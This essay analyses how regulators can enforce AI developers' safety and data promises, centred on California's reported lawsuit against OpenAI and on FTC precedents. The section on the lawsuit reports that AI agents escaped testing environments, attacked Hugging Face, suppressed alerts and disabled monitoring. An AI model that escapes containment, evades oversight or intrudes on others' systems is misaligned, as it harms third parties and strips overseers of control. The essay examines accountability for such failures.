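
The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

Suppose the developer's website says "We test every model for biological risks before release." The test logs would show that this was false, and no reasonable reader would take it to mean "most models". The FTC presumes that express claims are material. The developer might argue that this one isn't, because a customer who wants help with spreadsheets doesn't care about biological risks, but a bank choosing a supplier may well care.

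Whether a promise can be enforced depends heavily on its wording. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false. A promise about the future is also hard to enforce, because the company may have meant it at the time. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received it. If that is right, OpenAI broke its promise, but an enforcer would have a much stronger case if OpenAI had never intended to keep it, or had kept repeating it after abandoning it.

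The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. DoNotPay sold an AI service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay settled for $193,000. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its testing environment secure should have evidence that it is.

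AI companies make many of their safety claims in blog posts and reports, not advertisements. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), where it held that the state's consumer laws could apply to Nike's press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories. A customer can't tell from a shoe how the factory treated its workers, much as a user can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether anyone ran the safety tests. (A leaked audit had exposed the factory conditions. Nike settled before any court decided whether its statements were false.)

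### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General contrasts OpenAI's public assurances with its alleged conduct:

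| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents had escaped. |
| It tested models in environments strong enough to contain them. | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment that they could exploit. |
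| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It removed protections from experimental models and failed to follow its own internal policies. |

The claim of constant oversight is the easiest of these to test, because OpenAI's logs should record who or what was watching and when. The claim of "appropriate safeguards" is harder to test because it is closer to an opinion.

A claim of oversight can be partly true. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, OpenAI was monitoring the agent but was slow to stop it. METR has also testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to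 Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, so a promise of "constant oversight" may mislead readers who assume that people do the monitoring.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

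#### The two claims

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state only has to show that it was likely to deceive the public. A private plaintiff would also have to show a loss of money or property. California also alleges under this claim that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, and that allegation doesn't depend on any statement.

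The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers harm to a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's air. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable even without having made any promises.

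Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against paint makers for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids, partly because it didn't want to turn nuisance into a general law of dangerous products. OpenAI could make a similar objection, although California is challenging how it tests models, not just a product it sells.

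#### What California wants

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and abate the nuisance. The suit would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation proven at trial.

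The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the state as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of about $400,000. But in a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the false claims. If OpenAI had misled a million Californians, that method would bring the total to $5 billion. A court would probably set a far lower penalty, since it has discretion over the amount and the state would first have to show who received the statements.

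An injunction may be worth more than either sum, because it could cover tests that no customer ever sees.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, according to Broadband Breakfast. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem since the attack, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

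Other companies have the same problem, which could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim. If every leading developer loses control of agents, a court may struggle to decide what counts as reasonable testing. But the shared problem doesn't make OpenAI's own statements true. A complaint about unequal treatment also helped MD Anderson when it challenged its HIPAA penalty. California could answer a similar complaint from OpenAI by investigating the other developers.

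The argument about transparency is harder to accept in full. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time California sued, but had described more than 80 to investigators. In a framework published on 16 September, OpenAI had promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain" (Hindustan Times). It may still have been reviewing some of the unreported incidents, and not every loss of control is a successful attack. Still, the gap between the two numbers is a reason to ask whether OpenAI was keeping its public promise.

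The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September. Bonta's office moved from demanding documents to suing in about seven weeks, whereas OCR often takes years.

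No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations. The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, the latest news on the case, reports that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November.

### Why California used older laws than SB 53

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions of the Civil Code, and press accounts describe only those two claims. So the case doesn't appear to rest on SB 53, even though that law had been in force for six months when the attack happened. SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because a business practice that breaks another law can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

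California may have left out SB 53 for several reasons. The law deals only with catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer can break its framework without causing a catastrophe, but the state would have to identify a specific commitment in the framework and show that OpenAI didn't follow it. That would require internal records, which California says OpenAI refused to hand over. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the older laws also let the state ask for an injunction and the company's profits.

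Attorneys general made a similar choice with HIPAA when they sued over health data under state laws that offered more than the HITECH Act did. SB 53 is still useful because a published framework gives an enforcer a fixed text to compare with the company's conduct, including in a deception case. But California's choice suggests that a special AI law should give the enforcer at least the remedies it already has under general consumer law.

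### Who else is investigating

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Its lawyers can use these to compare what each company knew with what it was telling the public at the time.

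*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the inquiry without saying whether it had found any violation. Even if it finds one, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for allegedly breaking it. This form of graduated enforcement is slow, and it gives companies already under an order a much stronger reason to be careful than other companies have.

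States have sued OpenAI over other safety claims. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and fraud, among other claims. It asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times the amount in California's case (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued in their own states' courts, alleging that OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

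These cases concern harm to users, who can describe what happened to them, but cases about internal testing need investigators who can read logs and question engineers. In 2025, California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York announced its own enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, the day after California sued and about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect.

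The European Commission has begun with requests for information. Under the AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring a formal request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main duties. If California had an equivalent power, a company that answered a subpoena with blog posts would risk a large penalty for that alone. A request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and it is only the first of the Commission's powers.

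### When companies break promises about data

The FTC has much more experience with data promises than with AI safety. In several cases it has made companies delete both the data they misused and the models or algorithms they built with it.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | How the problem came to light | What had to be deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | An app said it wouldn't collect Facebook users' names or other identifying details, then did | A former employee and journalists | The data and anything derived from it, including algorithms |
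| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app used face recognition without the consent it had promised to get, and kept photos it had promised to delete | NBC News reported in 2019 that the company trained face recognition on users' photos | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data, and models trained on them |
| Amazon, 2023 | It told parents they could delete their children's Alexa recordings, but kept some of the data | Advocacy groups complained to the FTC in 2019 | Certain recordings and inactive child accounts, which Amazon also may not use for training |
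| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores used unreliable face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | A Reuters investigation in 2020 | Images and the algorithms built with them |

Rite Aid's case was about unfair conduct more than a broken promise. In all four cases, journalists, campaigners or a former insider had drawn attention to the company before the FTC acted, much as OCR learned of the Anthem breach from the news. Everalbum's users could not have known that the company still had their deleted photos.

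Everalbum paid no fine, but an order to delete a model can be a severe penalty. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and saves $50 million by using customers' conversations that it had promised to leave out. If being caught means losing the whole model, a chance of being caught above 5 percent is enough to deter the developer. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty also grows with the value of the model.

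The threat may be less believable for a leading AI company. A court might hesitate to order the destruction of a model that millions of people use when only a small part of its training data was improper. Developers also train new models on the output of old ones, so the order would have to specify which later models it covers. The FTC also can't easily check whether a company has deleted everything. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. This makes lying riskier, but the regulator still has to rely on the company's word unless it can inspect the company's systems.

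Data promises are harder to withdraw than safety promises. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, with changing its privacy policy and then renting out information it had collected under the old one. The company settled, and the FTC has since treated such retroactive changes as potentially unfair or deceptive. An AI company that told users it wouldn't train on their conversations can change that policy for future conversations, but training on the old ones would be legally risky. Safety commitments about models not yet built don't have this protection against retroactive changes, so a developer can usually drop them before they apply.

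European regulators can act without a public promise, because privacy law already sets duties for any company that handles personal data. In March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days after the breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices and ways for users to object to the use of their data for training.

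The Garante's investigation went beyond the bug. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had failed to inform people properly and hadn't notified the authority of the breach. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy over the relevant period. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026, so other regulators can't rely on it as settled precedent. The case still shows how a visible accident can lead an investigator to practices users couldn't have noticed, such as the choice of training data.

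### Whether enforcement will teach companies to say less

Deception law already exists, so an attorney general can use it today against a company of any size. A federal law that blocked AI-specific state rules might not affect it, depending on the wording. It is also easy to defend politically, since few people will argue that a company should be free to lie about its safety tests.

Enforcing these promises may lead lawyers to tell companies to promise less, because a developer that says nothing about its tests can't misrepresent them. It could also discourage candour after an incident. California built part of its case on OpenAI's own admissions, so another developer could conclude that it should investigate less or publish only what it must.

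Companies have reasons to keep making promises. Large customers ask about security before they sign contracts, and a developer that refuses to answer may lose the sale to one that does. An enforcer can also treat a statement as deceptive if leaving out an important fact makes it misleading. The nuisance and unfairness claims against OpenAI don't depend on what it promised. These incentives and legal options are of little help with a company whose customers never ask about security.

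A duty to publish a framework and follow it is a better answer, because companies could no longer choose to publish nothing. The state AI laws impose this duty on large developers but leave room for vague commitments, so legislators still need to set minimum contents. California's AB 2013 has the same problem with data. It requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data without specifying how detailed it must be. It also has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, according to LawAI. xAI has challenged AB 2013, arguing partly that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. In July 2026 California asked an appeals court to uphold a decision not to block the law, arguing that the disclosures are ordinary commercial speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate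 court* (2026)).

An enforcer could protect honest disclosure by reducing the penalty when a company reports promptly and completely, while still penalizing false assurances in full. OpenAI's admissions should count in its favour when a court decides how much it owes, but they don't excuse what it told the public beforehand. A duty to report incidents also helps, because a company that has to report an incident anyway has less to lose by being frank about it.

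Critics can also say that deception cases come too late. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe would be of little use to the victims. But the law doesn't require enforcers to wait for harm, because a developer that claims to have run tests it skipped has made a false claim whether or not anyone ever misuses the model. Enforcers wait only because they don't know the tests were skipped.

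An enforcer could learn more by asking for evidence before anything goes wrong. In 1971 the FTC began ordering companies in whole industries, starting with car makers, to send it the evidence behind their advertising claims. An attorney general or the FTC could do the same with AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. Each year, staff could list the factual safety and data claims on each company's website and demand the records that support them. A developer that had skipped its weapons tests would then have to withdraw its claim to have run them or lie to an investigator.
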